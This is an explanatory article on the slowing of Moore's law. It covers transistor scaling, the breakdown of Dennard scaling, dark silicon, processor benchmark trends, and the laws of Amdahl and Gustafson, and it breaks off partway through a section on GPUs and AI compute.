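# Whether Moore's law is ending, and what slower chip progress means for AI compute

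## What Moore's law says and which quantities are measured

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. It is named after Gordon Moore, who directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. The trend held so well for five decades that chipmakers planned their products around it, but engineers and executives now disagree about whether it is ending. This matters for artificial intelligence because developers have multiplied the computing power behind their largest models several-fold a year, and better chips account for part of that growth. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since people use "Moore's law" for the number of transistors, their density, their cost or the speed of the finished computer, and these have not changed at the same rate.

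### Transistors, chips and printing with light

A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. The voltage on one terminal, the gate, turns the current between two others, the source and the drain, on or off. Four transistors wired together can carry out a simple logical operation on two inputs, and a circuit of several thousand can multiply two numbers. A chip is a piece of silicon, often about the size of a thumbnail, that holds the transistors under a dozen or more layers of metal wiring.

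Manufacturers build many chips side by side on a silicon disc called a wafer. In photolithography, they coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film and project a shrunken image of a patterned plate, called a mask, onto it. A chemical bath removes the film where the light fell. They then etch the bare spots, add metal to them or implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, and repeat the cycle for the next layer. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines, so the most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers (billionths of a meter). Recent processes take about a thousand steps, according to WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023), and a flaw at almost any of them can ruin a chip. The share of chips that work is called the yield.

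### Moore's statements of 1965 and 1975

Moore's law began when Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, asked how many components (transistors, resistors, diodes or capacitors) a manufacturer should put on one chip to make each component as cheap as possible. A piece of silicon and its package cost about the same whether they hold ten components or twenty, so at first adding components lowers the cost of each. Past some point, adding more reduces the yield, the share of chips that work, so much that the cost per component rises again. Moore estimated that in 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had roughly doubled every year, and he saw no reason for the doubling to stop within ten years, which gave 65,000 components by 1975.

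A toy calculation, not Moore's own, shows what manufacturers had to do to keep up with Moore's law. Suppose a chip costs a fixed amount K to make, has n components that each work with probability p, and is useless if any component fails. The cost per component on a working chip is then K / (n × pⁿ), which is lowest when n is about 1 / (1 − p). For the lowest cost to fall at 50 components, about one component in 50 must be faulty, and for it to fall at 65,000, about one in 65,000. Doubling the lowest-cost number of components therefore requires halving the fault rate per component. Real defects affect areas of silicon, so manufacturers can lower this rate by making components smaller as well as by making the factory cleaner.

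Moore drew his trend line through only five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the law. The trend held, and ten years later Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, analyzed the sources of the growth to see how long it could last. Components per chip had increased about 65,000-fold since 1959. Larger chips contributed a factor of 20 and finer lines a factor of 32, or 640 together. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what Moore called circuit and device cleverness, which mostly meant wasting less of the surface on gaps and wiring between components. He thought designers could gain at most another factor of four that way. Without the contribution from cleverness, the 640-fold increase over 16 years is one doubling every 1.7 years, close to Moore's forecast of a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

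The 1975 curve also tracked a slightly different quantity. In 1965 Moore had used the number of components per chip at which each component cost least, but in 1975 he plotted the number on the most complex chips available. The familiar wording of the law comes from the 1975 version and leaves out cost. The physicist Carver Mead named the law. Companies then set their development schedules by it, so the museum's history describes the forecast as self-fulfilling.

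### What "2 nm" refers to

Chipmakers track their progress by process node, or generation of manufacturing, and name each node as a length. The name originally referred to the length of the transistor's gate, which was about half the distance from one wire to the next, but it no longer refers to an actual length. If a manufacturer makes every feature 30 percent shorter and 30 percent narrower, each takes up 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of its old area, so about twice as many fit in the same space.

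In *The Node Is Nonsense*, the journalist Samuel K. Moore dates the split between node names and gate lengths to the mid-1990s. Chipmakers shrank gates faster than other features to speed up switching, so the "130 nm" node had 70 nm gates. Later, leaking current made gates hard to shorten further, and Intel's "22 nm" node of 2011 had 26 nm gates, but the numbers in node names kept falling. In a passage quoted by EDACafe (2020), the engineers behind an industry roadmap complained that each name had become just 70 percent of the one before. Repeatedly multiplying 22 by 0.7 gives about 15, 11, 7.5, 5.3 and 3.7, close to the 14, 10, 7, 5 and 3 that companies used.

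Intel's 18A node, which went into production in 2025, shows how far node names now are from physical dimensions. The "A" stands for angstrom, a tenth of a nanometer, so the name suggests 1.8 nm. Yet the distance from one gate to the next is 50 nm, and the standard blocks used to build circuits are 160 or 180 nm tall, according to Intel (2026). Wccftech reports 32 nm between wires in the lowest metal layer. *Intel 4 CMOS Technology Featuring Advanced FinFET Transistors* (2022) describes an older node with the same 50 nm between gates and a slightly tighter 30 nm between wires. Intel improved 18A in other ways, including a new transistor shape and power wiring on the back of the wafer, which by Intel's measurements cuts the area of a finished circuit by 11 percent.

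Node names can't be compared across companies either. Jones (2025) noted in *IEDM 2025* that TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips for other companies, published no dimensions when it presented its 2 nm node. To tell whether transistors are still getting smaller, one has to look at density.

### Quantities that go by the same name

Transistor density is the number of transistors per square millimeter. It differs from the number per chip, because a larger chip holds more transistors without any advance in manufacturing. Samuel Moore reports that from 1971 to 2020 a transistor's length and width each shrank about 1,000-fold, while the number on a chip grew 15-million-fold. Smaller transistors account for a factor of a million, so the remaining factor of 15 must have come from bigger chips and tighter layouts.

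Density can improve at different rates in different parts of a chip. WikiChip Fuse calculated that logic circuits in TSMC's N3E, a version of its 3 nm node, were 1.56 times as dense as in the 5 nm generation, but the memory cells on the same chips had not shrunk. If logic fills half of a chip and nothing else shrinks, the whole chip is only about 1.2 times as dense.

Cost per transistor depends on the cost of a wafer as well as density, so it can rise even as transistors shrink. Early in 2025, a rumor put TSMC's price for a 2 nm wafer at $30,000, more than 1.5 times the 3 nm price, for about 1.15 times the density. At that price, each transistor would cost at least 30 percent more than at 3 nm. Jones thought the rumored price was too high for large orders.

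Processor speed is a separate quantity from transistor count. Clock speed is the number of cycles a processor runs per second, and single-thread performance is how fast one processor core works through one sequence of instructions. Gustavus Adolphus College's *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends* gives the rule of thumb that each doubling of transistors used to bring 1.4 times as many instructions per cycle and 1.4 times the clock speed, making a processor twice as fast. In later generations, clock speed had to stay fixed to keep power constant, because Dennard scaling, the rule that shrinking a transistor and its voltage together holds power per unit of area steady, had failed. Clock speeds stopped rising around 2010, according to The Shape of Code (2024), a blog on software data. Rupp's *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* found that transistor counts were still growing exponentially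 in 2018, with the extra transistors going into more cores. Single-thread performance was gaining mainly because compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, had improved.

For AI, the relevant quantity is FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a chip performs per second on numbers with a fractional part. AI chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units), are built to do many multiplications at once, and buyers care about their FLOP/s per chip, per dollar and per watt. The rating depends on the number format, which sets how many bits represent each number: 32 in FP32, 16 in FP16, 8 in FP8 and 4 in FP4. Circuits that multiply shorter numbers need fewer transistors and less energy, so designers can fit more of them on the same silicon by giving up some precision.

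NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026) of a keynote by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, gives a speed of 170 trillion FLOP/s for the company's 2016 DGX-1 computer, which had eight GPUs, and 3.6 million trillion for its 2026 Vera Rubin rack, which has 72. Per GPU, that is a rise from about 21 trillion to 50,000 trillion. But the 2016 figure is for 16-bit numbers and the 2026 figure is for 4-bit ones, and each Rubin GPU consists of two large chips in one package.

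The transistor counts in the table are from Jani (2021), in *50 Billion Transistors in 50 Years*.

| Quantity | What happened to it | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | From 2,300 to 54 billion in fifty years, or one doubling every two years | Jani |
| Transistor density | About 1.15 times higher from TSMC's 3 nm node to its 2 nm node | Jones |
| Clock speed | Flat since about 2010 | The Shape of Code |
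| Single-thread performance | Still rising in 2018, mainly through better compilers | Rupp |
| FLOP/s per AI chip | More than 2,000 times higher from 2016 to 2026, with shorter numbers | NVIDIA |
| Power needed at the same speed | 30 percent lower from TSMC's 3 nm node to its 2 nm node | Jones |

Training compute is the total number of operations a developer uses to train a model, and it is a product of four things:

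training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds of training

Utilization is the share of peak speed that a training run achieves. In a hypothetical run, 10,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, at 40 percent utilization for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Smaller transistors directly affect only one of the four factors, the peak speed of each chip. They can also let a developer afford more chips, but only if they lower the cost of a given amount of computing.

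### What each side means by the law

Huang is the best-known proponent of the view that Moore's law is over. In the March 2026 keynote, he said it had "run out of steam". In Berlin that October, he said it had basically reached its end, according to a Chinese news report, 每日经济新闻's *英伟达黄仁勋：人工智能正在推动人类历史上规模最为庞大的基础设施建设* (2026). Chipmakers and the Belgian chip research institute imec argue that it continues in a changed form.

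Huang used Moore's law to mean performance that doubles every couple of years at about the same price. In the NVIDIA keynote, he estimated that better transistors alone would have made one recent generation of the company's AI chips about 1.5 times as fast as the previous one. He compared that with a 35-fold gain in output per watt when the chips run AI models, which he credited to redesigning chips, networks and software together. Nvidia sells the redesigned systems, so he has a reason to understate the transistors' contribution.

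Kevin Zhang, a senior executive at the chipmaker TSMC, said in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC SVP Kevin Zhang opens up on process technology development* that each process generation still brings about 20 percent more density, 30 percent better power efficiency and 15 percent more performance, and that he expects this to continue. In another interview, reported in Wccftech's *TSMC Doesn't Care if Moore's Law is Alive or Dead*, he said "I don't care if Moore's Law is alive or dead" so long as the technology keeps improving.

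Zhang's figures are consistent with Huang's claim. At 20 percent per generation, density needs almost four generations to double, which takes eight to eleven years if generations are two to three years apart. Kressel, in *The end of Moore's Law?*, an essay for the OECD, likewise cites industry sources who expect density to double over ten years. Density therefore no longer doubles every two years, but it is still growing, and whether to call that "Moore's law" is a matter of taste. *Is Moore's law dead?*, from imec, says that the traditional form of the law may be slowing while engineers find other routes to progress, such as stacking layers of transistors. Stacking would put more transistors above each square millimeter even if none of them shrank, but it would not necessarily make them cheaper, since the manufacturer still has to build every layer.

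## Why smaller transistors stopped making chips faster

Until the early 2000s, shrinking transistors made processors faster and fit more transistors on each chip. A smaller transistor switches faster, and if its voltage falls too, it uses less power, so twice as many can run on the same area of silicon without producing more heat. These speed gains ended when the voltage stopped falling, although transistors kept shrinking.

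### How Dennard scaling worked

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM (1974) worked out the rule behind the gains in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. Under this rule, a manufacturer divides every length in a transistor by the same factor k, including the thickness of the insulating layer between gate and channel and the width and length of the channel, which is the strip of silicon under the gate that carries the current. The manufacturer also divides the voltages by k and multiplies the concentration of implanted atoms by k. An electric field is a voltage divided by a distance, so the fields inside the transistor stay the same, and electrons move through it as fast as before.

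The current per unit of channel width does not change, so a channel 1/k as wide carries 1/k of the current. The gate's capacitance, or the charge it holds per volt, is proportional to its area divided by the thickness of the insulator. The area falls by k² and the thickness by k, so the capacitance falls by k. A transistor has done its job once its current has delivered the charge that the next gate needs, which takes

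delay = capacitance × voltage / current

All three terms on the right fall by a factor of k, so the delay does too. Each transistor's power is voltage times current, so it falls by a factor of k². But k² times as many transistors fit on each square millimeter, so power per unit of area stays the same.

If the scaling factor k is 1.4 for one generation, each transistor is 0.71 times as long and as wide, so twice as many fit in the same area. Each uses half the power and takes 0.71 times as long to switch, which allows a clock 1.4 times as fast. A hypothetical 50-watt chip with 100 million transistors at 2 gigahertz (GHz, billions of cycles per second) becomes a 50-watt chip with 200 million transistors at 2.8 GHz. Together, its transistors can switch 2 × 1.4 = 2.8 times as many times per second.

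Dennard and colleagues tested the rule with k = 5 by building transistors with gate insulators 100 nm and 20 nm thick. When they rescaled voltage and current by five, the two transistors' current curves nearly matched. The threshold voltage, at which the gate turns the transistor on, also fell by a factor of five, from about 2 volts to 0.4. But a little current flows even below the threshold, and the change in gate voltage needed to shut it off was as large in the small transistor as in the big one.

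Manufacturers followed the rule only loosely. Chips ran at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s while their features shrank from 2 micrometers to 0.5, according to *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, a 2005 paper by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues from Stanford, Intel and IBM. Chipmakers could keep the voltage constant because they were moving to CMOS, a type of circuit that draws current mainly when it switches and needed about a tenth of the power of the circuits it replaced. From the mid-1990s until the 130 nm node, voltage fell roughly in line with feature size.

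Even so, power per unit of area rose 30-fold. Designers were doubling the clock speed each generation, although faster transistors alone gave only a 1.4-fold increase. Much of the rest came from splitting each instruction into more, shorter steps, so fewer transistors had to switch one after another within a cycle. Processors were therefore getting hotter well before Dennard scaling failed.

### The same shrink at a fixed voltage

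The power a circuit spends on switching is proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Voltage matters most because it is squared in the power formula. The table compares a generation in which voltage falls with one in which it doesn't. Each number is a multiple of the previous generation's value.

| After one generation with k = 1.4 | Voltage shrinks too | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
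| Voltage | 0.71 | 1 |
| Capacitance | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Clock speed | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Switching power per transistor | 0.5 | 1 |
| Transistors per unit of area | 2 | 2 |
| Switching power per unit of area | 1 | 2 |

The 50-watt chip now needs 100 watts after one generation and 200 after two, and the heat has to leave through the same area. In *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (2006), Dennard, Cai and Kumar projected the same fourfold rise.

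Suppose the cooling system can remove only 50 watts. Even at 2 GHz, the new chip would draw about 70 watts, because it has twice as many transistors, each with 0.71 times the capacitance. The designer has to slow the clock to 1.4 GHz, or run half of the transistors at 2.8 GHz and leave the other half idle. Either way, the new chip does 1.4 times as much switching as the old one, compared with 2.8 times under Dennard scaling.

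### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor's speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds its threshold voltage. If the threshold is 0.3 volts, cutting the supply from 1.0 volt to 0.7 reduces the excess from 0.7 volts to 0.4, and the transistor slows down. To lower the supply without losing speed, manufacturers have to lower the threshold too, which makes transistors leak more current.

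When a transistor is off, an energy barrier keeps most electrons from flowing from source to drain. Heat gives the electrons in the source a spread of energies, so a few always have enough to cross the barrier. Their number falls exponentially as the barrier rises. Reducing the threshold voltage lowers the barrier, and at room temperature each 60-millivolt reduction increases leakage about tenfold. A 100-millivolt reduction therefore multiplies leakage by 10^(100/60), or about 46.

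The 60 millivolts follow from the temperature. An electron's typical thermal energy, expressed as a voltage, is about 26 millivolts at room temperature, and multiplying this by the natural logarithm of 10 gives about 60. The calculation does not depend on the transistor's size, so shrinking the transistor does not lower the figure.

Real transistors leak more than this ideal because the gate controls the barrier imperfectly and working chips are hot. Horowitz and colleagues used figures that imply about 80 millivolts for each tenfold change in leakage, and Dennard and colleagues in 2006 gave about 100 at high operating temperatures. At those values, lowering the threshold by 100 millivolts multiplies leakage by about 18 or 10, respectively. These multipliers are smaller than in the ideal case, but the leakage starts out higher. A 0.3-volt threshold reduces the current by a factor of 100,000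 in the ideal case, but by a factor of only 1,000 at 100 millivolts per tenfold change.

Designers deliberately accepted some leakage because a lower threshold voltage lets a circuit reach the same speed at a lower supply voltage, which saves switching power. Up to a point, this saving exceeds the extra leakage. Horowitz and colleagues found that the best balance came when leakage was about 30 percent of switching power. For a simple 90 nm circuit at 80 °C, they calculated a best threshold of 182 millivolts with a 1-volt supply, 189 with 0.7 volts and 321 with 0.55 volts. Below 1 volt, a lower supply no longer called for a lower threshold, so circuits became slower. In 2006 Dennard and colleagues likewise concluded that the 90 nm generation, at 1 to 1.2 volts, had reached the optimum. Lowering both voltages again would have increased total power at a given speed.

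Variation between chips made the problem worse. Leakage differed about tenfold across a factory's output, so designers had to raise threshold voltages enough to keep the leakiest chips within limits. Dennard and colleagues estimated that a chip without this variation could do each operation at the same speed with half the energy.

Cooling the chip would reduce the 60 millivolts, and the 1974 paper discussed this option. For leakage to scale with the other quantities, engineers would have to divide the absolute temperature by k every generation. Starting at 27 °C with k = 1.4, the chip would have to run at about −59 °C after one generation and −120 °C after two. Electrons also move more easily through cold silicon, so the rule for how current scales would no longer have held.

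### Thin insulators and slow wires

Dennard scaling also requires a thinner gate insulator in each generation. According to slides from MIT Lincoln Laboratory (Keast, 2006), by 2003 the insulator was about 1.2 nm thick, or three to four molecules, and manufacturers had stopped thinning it. Electrons can tunnel through a layer this thin, crossing a barrier they lack the energy to climb. The tunneling current grows exponentially as the layer gets thinner.

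Intel engineers Thompson, Packan and Bohr had warned in *MOS Scaling* that silicon dioxide, the usual insulator, would reach a fundamental limit, and called for materials with a higher dielectric constant. A thicker layer of such a material gives the gate the same capacitance as a thinner layer of silicon dioxide. Intel introduced a hafnium-based insulator of this kind with its 45 nm node in 2007.

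Keast had blamed the insulator for the stall in processor speed and said further gains depended on replacing it. Chipmakers did replace it, but clock speeds did not return to their earlier rate of growth. This is good evidence that the threshold voltage limited speed more than the insulator did.

The wires between transistors were a separate problem, which Dennard and colleagues described in 1974. A wire's resistance is proportional to its length divided by its cross-section. When every dimension shrinks by a factor of k, the length falls by k and the cross-section by k², so resistance rises by k. Capacitance falls by k. The time a signal takes to travel along the wire depends on resistance times capacitance, so it stays the same. Transistors meanwhile become 1.4 times as fast each generation, so a signal that once crossed a wire in a tenth of a clock cycle takes about half a cycle five generations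 later.

The problem is worse for wires that cross the whole chip. They get thinner but not shorter, so each generation their resistance doubles while their capacitance stays the same, which doubles their delay. Designers can make long wires thicker or add amplifiers, called repeaters, along the way, but thick wires take up room and repeaters use energy. In very narrow wires, the copper itself also conducts less well because electrons scatter off the wires' surfaces.

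### Intel's cancellations in 2004

In May 2004 Intel dropped Tejas, the planned successor to its Pentium 4 desktop processor, along with a server chip named Jayhawk. It moved the engineers to dual-core chips, which put two processors on one piece of silicon. A spokesperson described this as "reprioritizing our resources", according to Semiconductor Digest's *Intel drops products, refocuses on "dual core"* (2004). Another spokesperson told IT World Canada that engineering and manufacturing difficulties had nothing to do with the decision.

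Other accounts contradict the denial. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* links the decision to high power consumption and trouble producing high-frequency chips at 90 nm. The Kurzweil Library's *Intel's Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall*, which summarizes a New York Times report, says Intel acknowledged a "thermal wall". It also quotes Bernard Meyerson, chief technologist of IBM's systems and technology group, as saying that "classical scaling is dead."

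Intel's decisions that October fit the second explanation better. It canceled a 4 GHz Pentium 4 that it had already postponed and stayed at 3.8 GHz, as The Register's *Intel decides speed matters less these days, kills 4GHz Pentium* (2004) reported. To improve performance, it planned to double the chip's cache (a small, fast memory on the processor) and work on dual-core designs.

The cancellation ended a 25-year run in which Intel's clock speeds rose more than 750-fold from 5 megahertz in 1979, according to Gruener in *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*. They doubled about every 2.6 years. Ten more years at that pace would have brought processors to roughly 54 gigahertz.

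*Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (Giasemis, 2025) also dates the plateau in clock speeds to 2004 and attributes it to the breakdown of Dennard scaling. This date and the earlier one of about 2010 could both be right if slower chips kept catching up after the fastest ones had stalled.

Physics and chip design both contributed to the slowdown. Horowitz and colleagues noted that designers had stopped raising clock speeds faster than the transistors themselves improved. Even with perfect Dennard scaling, clock speeds would therefore have risen by a factor of about 1.4 per generation from then on, instead of doubling. Benchmarks are needed to measure how much this affected the speed of actual programs.

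### Dark silicon

When a chip has more transistors than its power budget can support, some have to slow down or turn off. In *GreenDroid*, Goulding, Sampson and colleagues (2010) called this the "utilization wall" and wrote that the percentage of a chip that can switch at once drops exponentially with each generation. Engineers call the part that has to stay off "dark silicon."

In *Power Challenges May End the Multicore Era* (2013), Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues tried to estimate how much of future chips would go unused. They projected the size, speed and power of transistors from the 45 nm node to 8 nm, using both the industry's optimistic roadmap and a more cautious forecast. They used measurements of 20 Intel and AMD processors to derive the least area and power a core needs for a given speed. They then searched for the best arrangement of cores for each of a set of highly parallel programs,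 keeping the chip's area and power fixed.

"Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling" projected that by the 8 nm node, then expected in 2018, as much as half of a chip would have to stay switched off to keep within its power limit. Over ten years and five chip generations, performance would rise 7.9-fold under an optimistic roadmap for transistor improvements and 3.7-fold under a cautious one, compared with 32-fold if it doubled every generation. Part of the shortfall came from the software, because some programs had parts that could not run in parallel and so gained little from extra cores.

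Sohail, Thottethodi and Vijaykumar objected to forecasts of this kind in *Dark Silicon is Sub-Optimal and Avoidable* (2011). One way to avoid dark silicon is to run every core at a slightly lower voltage, which reduces the energy per operation more than it reduces speed. Dennard and colleagues had calculated in 2006 that a modest cut in voltage would let a 32 nm chip run four times as many processors as a 65 nm chip, each about 32 percent faster, with no increase in total power. They assumed that manufacturers would control the variation between transistors that made low voltages difficult to use.

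The calculation that produced the half-dark processor assumed that chips would stay the same size, but Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues thought smaller chips were more likely. Semiconductor Engineering describes much the same outcome, with designers using smaller chips, or combining chiplets in one package, instead of powering down large areas of a big chip.

Another response, which AI chips follow, is to use transistors for circuits that do one kind of work. A general-purpose processor uses much of its energy on overhead such as fetching and decoding instructions, and Horowitz and colleagues pointed out that specialized hardware can save both energy and time by avoiding it. A specialized circuit may sit idle when a program doesn't need it, but it uses little power while idle.

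### Transistor counts after 2004

After 2004, manufacturers kept adding transistors to chips and controlled the heat by holding down clock speeds and switching off circuits that were not in use. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) concludes that Moore's law could not have lasted for decades without Dennard scaling, because a chip with ever more transistors would eventually melt unless each one gave off less heat. This is a reasonable account of the years before 2004, but it is too strong a claim about the years after.

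Nine years after the Pentium cancellation, Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues wrote that transistor area was still shrinking at its historic rate but transistor power was not. James says in *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore* that new materials and transistor shapes sustained Moore's law into the 2020s. These included the hafnium insulators, channels of stretched silicon that electrons cross faster, and FinFETs, whose channel stands upright like a fin so that the gate can wrap around three sides of it and reduce leakage.

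Transistor counts are consistent with this. According to Intel, a 90 nm Pentium 4 desktop processor from the end of the clock race had 169 million transistors on 135 square millimeters, or about 1.25 million per square millimeter. The largest chip in Jani's 2021 count had 54 billion transistors, 320 times as many, which is a doubling about every two years over some 16 years. Density rose by less than 320-fold because the later chip is also much larger.

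Dennard scaling ended around 2004, but Moore's law continued for at least 15 more years if it means growth in transistors per chip. Huang uses the term to mean growth in performance, which lost its main source when Dennard scaling ended.

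## How processor benchmarks slowed and computing became parallel

Benchmarks, standard programs timed on different computers, show how much the end of Dennard scaling slowed gains in the speed of real software. The longest record comes from SPEC CPU, a set of programs that an industry consortium first released in 1989 and has revised every few years. It includes compilers, data compressors and a chess engine. A computer's score is an average of how many times faster it runs these programs than a reference machine. SPEC scores integer programs, which mostly handle whole numbers, separately from scientific ones.

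### Growth rates since 1978

John Hennessy and David Patterson update the best-known chart of the integer scores in each edition of their textbook, most recently *Computer Architecture* (2025), written with Kozyrakis. Its opening chapter, *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2026), puts the total gain since 1978 at about 90,000-fold and divides it into five periods. The doubling times in the table are calculated from the growth rates.

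| Period | Growth per year | Years to double | What ended the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | 25% | 3.1 | Growth sped up as new processor designs arrived |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 | Power limits, and too few instructions that one core could run at once |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 | Limits on how much work several cores could share |
| 2011–2015 | under 12% | over 6 | Slower growth in transistor counts |
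| Since 2015 | 9% | 8 | |

Processor performance grew 52 percent a year for seventeen years, which multiplied it by about 1,200. Hennessy and colleagues estimate that better chip technology alone would have given growth of 35 percent a year, or a factor of about 160. Processor design supplied the remaining factor of 7.5 through caches and instruction-level parallelism, which means running several instructions at once when none needs another's result.

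Instruction-level parallelism ran into limits because programs branch so often. Roughly one instruction in four is a branch, where the next step depends on a result, and a core that works ahead has to predict which way each branch will go. A core with 60 instructions in progress has predicted about 15 branches. If each prediction is right 99 percent of the time, all 15 are right only 86 percent of the time, and the core discards the work it did after a wrong one. Even now, one core of an AMD server processor completes an average of about 2.9 instructions per cycle on SPEC's newest integer programs, according to *Performance Characterization of SPEC CPU 2026 on AMD EPYC 9755 Processor* (2026).

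At the rates in the table, processors became about 15 times as fast from 2003 to 2022. If growth of 52 percent a year had continued over that period, they would have become about 2,900 times as fast.

The most recent rate is less certain than the earlier ones. *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2019), from the textbook's previous edition, put growth since 2015 at only 3.5 percent a year, or one doubling every 20 years, and attributed this to the end of Moore's law. At that time there were too few results from the 2017 version of SPEC to plot. The new figure of 9 percent is closer to that of The Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026), which found growth of 10.5 percent a year over the life of the 2017 version. For the 1990s, though, the blog found only about 26 percent a year, half of Hennessy and Patterson's rate. This may be because the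 blog fitted a trend to the whole range of desktop-like computers, while Hennessy and Patterson follow the leading processors.

The chart also measures more than single-thread performance, because since 2007 the top scores have come from compilers that automatically spread parts of a program over several cores. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) removed this effect and found growth of 21 percent a year after 2004, close to the textbook's 23 percent, so the distortion was small at first. For scientific programs, growth fell from 64 percent a year to the same 21 percent.

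The textbook's explanation for the years since 2015 is weaker. As evidence that Moore's law has slowed, Hennessy and colleagues note that Apple's M2 has 20 billion transistors, well short of the 106 billion they would have expected by 2022. But the M2 is a laptop chip, and a year earlier Jani had counted 54 billion transistors on the largest chip. It is also hard to make a single core faster by adding transistors, so its benchmark scores could stall even if transistor counts kept doubling on schedule.

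### What the scores leave out

Each new version of SPEC changes the programs, so researchers have to use computers that ran both the old and new versions to link their scores. One program can also distort a score. *A Detailed Historical and Statistical Analysis of the Influence of Hardware Artifacts* (2024) found that libquantum, a simulator of quantum computers, had an undue influence on integer results.

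The newest version, which Madhav, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe in *SPEC CPU*, covers only programs in C, C++ and Fortran. It excludes Java and Python because their running times vary too much between runs. The developers also remove code written for one type of processor and aim for programs to spend at least 95 percent of their time outside the operating system. *Adaptation Fidelity of SPEC CPU2026* (2026) measured how such changes affected 23 of the programs. Some ran 1.08 to 1.44 times as fast as the originals, mainly because they no longer waited for disks and other devices. The chess engine Stockfish ran slower because it had lost its hand-tuned code.

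It is hard to tell from benchmark scores alone why processors improved. The Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) fitted a formula to 9,161 results from 2017 to 2024. Across the range of systems on sale, differences in memory bandwidth changed the score by a factor of about two, and differences in clock speed by only about 1.2. The small effect of clock speed is consistent with the stall in clock speeds, but the formula probably exaggerates the role of memory. Newer processors come with faster memory, so some of the gains from better cores are counted as effects of memory.

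SPEC CPU tests only general-purpose processors (CPUs), so its main omission for AI is GPUs. The 16-bit FLOP/s of Nvidia's data-center GPUs grew 68.7 percent a year, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), almost as fast as desktop processors improved in the late 1990s. However, that figure is for rated peak speed, which programs rarely reach.

### Several cores instead of one

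Chipmakers responded to the power limit by putting several cores on each chip. Under Pollack's rule, a rule of thumb, a core's speed grows with the square root of its transistor count. A designer with twice as many transistors can therefore build one core that is 1.4 times as fast, or two of the old cores that together do twice the work. Two cores are better if the programmer can divide the work between them.

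In the 1960s the same comparison had favored the single processor. Gene Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, cited data in which performance grew with the square of a computer's cost, so doubling the hardware in one machine could make it four times as fast. Two processors sharing a memory would need 2.2 times the hardware of one and give only 1.8 times the performance.

Amdahl also pointed out a limit on parallel computers that did not depend on cost. About 40 percent of the instructions in typical programs were "housekeeping", such as managing data, and this work seemed to be sequential. A special-purpose system might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it by a factor of three. The whole program could therefore run at most five to seven times as fast, however many processors did the rest.

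His paper contains no equation, but Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, gives the usual form. If a fraction s of the running time on one processor is sequential, and N processors share the rest equally, then

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / N)

If 95 percent of a job that takes 1,000 minutes on one processor can run in parallel, 1,000 processors cut that part from 950 minutes to 0.95, but the sequential part still takes 50. The whole job takes 50.95 minutes, so it runs about 20 times as fast. A million processors would be barely faster than 1,000, because they wouldn't shorten the sequential part. If 99.99 percent of the job is parallel, 1,000 processors finish the parallel part in about 1 minute and the sequential part takes 0.1, so the job runs about 900 times as fast.

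Real programs differ widely in how much of their work is parallel. *SPEC CPU2026* (2026) tested the new benchmark's multi-threaded programs and found that some kept getting faster up to 144 threads (sequences of instructions that run simultaneously). A program that solves scheduling-type puzzles stopped improving at four threads.

### Gustafson's reply

Gustafson, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, objected that Amdahl's law assumes a fixed problem size. People who get a larger computer usually give it a larger problem, such as a simulation with a finer grid, and keep the running time about the same. The parallel work then grows with the machine, while sequential tasks such as loading the program stay roughly constant.

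He therefore asked how long one processor would need for the enlarged problem. If a fraction s of the time on the parallel machine is sequential, then

scaled speedup = N − (N − 1) × s

With 1,000 processors and 5 percent sequential time, the scaled speedup is 950. On a 1,024-processor machine, Gustafson and colleagues reported speedups of 1,021 for calculating the stresses in a beam, 1,020 for simulating surface waves and 1,016 for simulating an unstable fluid.

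The two formulas are consistent, because s means something different in each. In Gustafson's example, one processor would spend 0.05 units of time on the sequential part and 950 on the parallel part. The sequential share on one processor is therefore about 0.005 percent, and with that value Amdahl's formula also gives 950. In practice, the benefit of more processors depends on what the user wants. They help a forecaster who wants a more detailed weather map by morning, but a forecaster who wants today's map sooner soon reaches Amdahl's limit. Developers of neural networks have mostly been like the first forecaster, using larger computers to train larger networks on more data.

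### GPUs and the arithmetic of neural networks

Extra cores run into the same power limit, so designers have since added GPUs and other accelerators, which do more work per watt, according to *A 20-Year Retrospective on Power and Thermal Modeling and Management* (2025).

A GPU has thousands of simple arithmetic units. In Nvidia's designs, each instruction directs 32 operations, so the GPU fetches and decodes it once for all of them. While one group of operations waits for data from memory, the GPU works on another. This design works poorly for programs with many branches but very well for doing the same arithmetic on many numbers, as game graphics require.

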